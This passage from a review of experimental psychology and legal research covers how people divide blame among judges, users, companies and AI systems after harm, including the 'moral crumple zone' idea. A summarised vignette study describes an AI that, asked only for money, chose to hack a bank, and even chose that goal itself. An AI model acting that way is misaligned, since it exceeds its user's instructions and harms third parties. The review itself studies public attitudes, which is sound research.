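Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the loss would have been without each party, which is close to the "but for" test. The answers for the user and the system did not reliably differ, although participants considered the user more of a cause. When people call something "the cause", they evidently consider more than whether the harm would have happened without it.

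### Does an algorithm protect the judge from blame?

Legal scholars have worried that judges could use an algorithm to escape blame for their mistakes, and that the public would blame judges more for rejecting its advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public reacts in these ways.

Participants read about a judge deciding whether to give a repeat drunk driver probation or send him to prison. In every version she chose probation, and he later drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one of the seven versions she decided alone. In the other six she had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and the advice was either for probation, which she followed, or for prison, which she rejected.

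The first study combined two representative American samples, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and one of 1,842. Participants rated how much they blamed each party on a scale from 1 to 10. They blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale, and a judge who had rejected the advice slightly more, by about 6 per cent. It made no reliable difference whether the advice came from the algorithm, the officer or both.

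People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Ozer and colleagues warn that the increases in blame for the judge were small. A second study of 1,423 people found increases in the same direction that were too small to distinguish from chance. The safest reading is that advice made little difference to how much people blamed the judge. It also had no detectable effect on whether participants said they would vote for her.

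In the second study, Ozer and colleagues looked for an explanation. Participants who thought the judge should have relied more on her own judgement blamed her more for agreeing with the algorithm. The researchers estimate that this attitude accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of following the advice. The estimate is uncertain because the effect itself might have been zero, and because participants who were already angry with the judge might have been more likely to say that she had not thought for herself. One participant comment about judges was "they hold the office", which is close to Cane's argument that responsibility goes with authority.

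When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants who trusted experts most blamed her about a third more than those who trusted them least. For a judge worried about public opinion, the safest response to a recommendation may therefore depend on how much her voters trust experts.

Despite these results, Kentucky judges may still have followed recommendations to protect their reputations, since judges may expect a protection that the public does not give them. The advice also differed, because in Kentucky the legislature itself recommended release. Voters may excuse a judge more readily for following a law than for following a computer.

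The experiment also covered only one kind of mistake. In every version the judge was too lenient and a bystander died, as June Rodgers alleged about the release of Jules Black. The experiment did not test how people would respond if the judge kept a harmless man in prison because of an inflated score. They might excuse the judge for being cautious, or they might think that the judge and the developer had both wronged him.

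### Where blame goes when the AI cannot pay

People may blame an AI system, but a court cannot make it pay, which leaves the question of who takes its share. Nguyen and colleagues first asked mock jurors to divide 100 per cent of the fault among the AI system, the company that provided it, the person who used it, and the victim. Each juror judged two of four stories, none of which concerned sentencing: a scam that faked a kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data.

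About 36 per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. Jurors did so more often when the company had also contributed to the harm. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI system.

Suppose a juror first assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system, and then has to divide the fault without the AI system. If he thinks the company should answer for its product, he will raise the company's share to 55 per cent and leave the others unchanged. If he scales up the three remaining shares in proportion, he will give about 12 per cent to the victim, 47 to the company and 41 to the user. One participant who started with exactly these four figures ended with 25 per cent for the victim, 30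 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell although the story had not changed.

Blame moved to the user, the victim or both in 73 per cent of the judgements that had originally blamed the AI system. Excluding jurors who only scaled up the remaining shares, the figure was 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the user or the victim, but the higher one matters more to a victim who receives less money whether or not jurors changed their minds.

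Jurors sometimes have a reason to adjust the percentages of fault to get the financial result they want. Under one rule, a victim who is at least 50 per cent at fault gets nothing. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers taught some participants rules like this and showed them the financial effect of each division of fault. Jurors moved a share of fault across the rule's threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 when they had not learned such a rule. One juror reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent while giving the same reasons as before. Across all the rules, the results shifted by about four percentage points in the victim's favour. Most jurors therefore seem to have kept the question of fault separate from the question of who should get the money, in line with Hart's distinction between blame and legal liability.

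### Shares of 100 and separate ratings

The response format can create an apparent shift in blame even when nobody has changed their mind. The mock jurors assigned percentages that had to total 100, so raising one party's share meant lowering another's. Participants in the probation experiment rated each party separately and could blame all of them more.

Suppose someone rates a judge's blame at 8 out of 10, and an agency's and a developer's at 4 each. As shares of the total, these ratings are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If she then decides that the tool also deserves a 4 but keeps her other ratings the same, the first three shares fall to 40, 20 and 20 per cent. A researcher who had asked only for shares might wrongly conclude that she had shifted blame from the judge to the tool.

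Shares also don't measure the total amount of blame. Someone who thinks all three parties behaved terribly and someone who thinks they made small mistakes can both split the blame 50, 25 and 25.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) ran three studies of whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. Participants read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 participants divided responsibility between the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Participants rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about four more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about three fewer for the company.

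The second study asked participants to rate the blame of the AI and the company separately. Some of its 163 participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking and had a dog. They blamed the AI more than the other participants did, but they did not blame the company less. The third study again asked participants to divide a total of 100 between the parties. The company's share fell again when the AI had a name and a personality, but the result was only just statistically significant. Joo therefore advises caution about the apparent scapegoating. The studies also used different stories, so the response format may not be the only reason their results differed.

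The same problem affects a finding that seems to point the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of errors in processing bank loans, with 1,801 participants. In the stories, an employee worked with either an AI system or another person, and participants were not told which of the two had made the mistake. They held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being the employee.

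In most of these studies, participants divided responsibility by moving a slider between the employee at one end and the partner at the other. In the fourth study, participants who read about a third person gave the employee 64 points out of 100 if the partner was an AI, leaving 36 for the AI, and 55 if the partner was human, leaving 45 for the colleague. Because any points taken from the partner go to the employee, the slider can't distinguish blaming the employee more from blaming an AI less than a human colleague. Researchers would need separate ratings of the employee and the partner to tell whether participants thought worse of the employee.

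Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, which explained a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. Participants' views on whether the AI had a mind did not explain the effect. But the members of the loan teams were partners, while a judge alone has the authority to pass a sentence, so her responsibility is not in doubt in the way the employee's was.

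People can hold a human less responsible when an AI is involved, even when they rate the two separately. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants to rate the responsibility of a driver and of the car's AI warning system on separate 200-point scales. After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points lower when the system was on than when it was off, although most of them described the system as a mere tool. When the researchers removed the AI label from the system, the driver's rating fell by about 17 points, which they did not treat as a reliable effect.

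Separate ratings allow a trade-off without forcing one, so any trade-off that appears is better evidence of what people think. People reduced the driver's responsibility somewhat, but not the judge's. This may be because a driver needs help to notice a hazard in time, whereas people expect a judge to weigh advice and reach her own decision. No experiment has compared the two cases directly.

Neither format suits every purpose. A $100,000 loss is a fixed sum, so jurors who divide it between the parties have to use shares, as Colorado's new law requires for discrimination claims. But blame has no fixed total, because a careless assessor is no less careless if the developer was careless too.

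### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly protect the technology, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. She also calls such operators "liability sponges". Other writers use "liability sink" for someone who ends up legally liable for a system's failure, which is narrower than being blamed for it.

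Elish based her argument on accidents and their news coverage. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and the cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge of the water level and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

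*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper also warns that putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability from the provider of an AI system to its users. Courts that defend a risk tool by noting that a judge makes the final decision face a similar objection.

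The claim is that people blame the human for more than she could control, and that this protects the technology or its makers. A good test of the first part would vary how much control the human had. Few of the experiments did this, and those that did were not about courts.

| Study | Does it concern courts? | How participants answered | Did it vary the human's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Yes, bail | Agreement with separate statements | No |
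| Ozer and colleagues | Yes, probation | Separate blame ratings | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Civil juries, but not sentencing | Shares of 100 | No |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | No, bank loans | Mostly a slider between two parties | No |
| Joo | No, various incidents | Shares in two studies, separate ratings in one | No |
| Longin and colleagues | No, driving | Separate ratings | No |
| Carro and Lagnado | No, bank hacking | Separate ratings | Yes |

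The hacking stories give some support to the first part of Elish's claim. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 when he had ordered the hacking, 50 when he had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, and 49 when the AI had chosen both the goal and the method. They took his control into account, but still held him partly to blame for a crime he had neither requested nor planned. They may have thought he should not have been using such a system at all. They also blamed the AI much more, at 73, so he was hardly taking the blame in its place.

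People seem to feel less responsible for a failure when they had no choice about what to do. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. When it got into trouble, they could choose from six actions, but for some participants an AI had blocked all but four, two or one. In the last round the drone crashed whatever they did. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. However, participants were judging themselves, and the public might judge them differently.

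A person may feel responsible just because she can choose between two actions, even if the choice gives her no real influence. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". A judge who can accept or reject a score but cannot find out whether it is right may be in a similar position.

The evidence that blaming the human protects the technology is mixed. In the probation experiment, people blamed the algorithm as well as the judge, but some of the mock jurors gave the company less than its proportional share once they could no longer blame its AI system. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to their hacking story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one. This suggests that how much people blame the nearest human depends partly on whether anyone has told them about the others. It also supports Elish's concern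 about news coverage, because people who read a report that mentions only the operator have nobody else to consider.

The judge in the probation experiment was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because she was free to reject the advice and, as far as participants knew, nothing prevented her from considering the case properly. Blaming her for a poor decision might be harsh, but the decision was within her control. A Kentucky judge with only a few minutes on the phone and no access to the checklist would be a much better test. Researchers could describe this judge to some participants and a judge with a full hearing to others, then ask separately about contribution, duties, reasons and blame. If people blamed both judges equally for an error that only the judge with the full hearing could have found, the worry about crumple zones would apply to courts too.

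Even then, an American judge would be an unlikely liability sink, because she is immune from paying damages.
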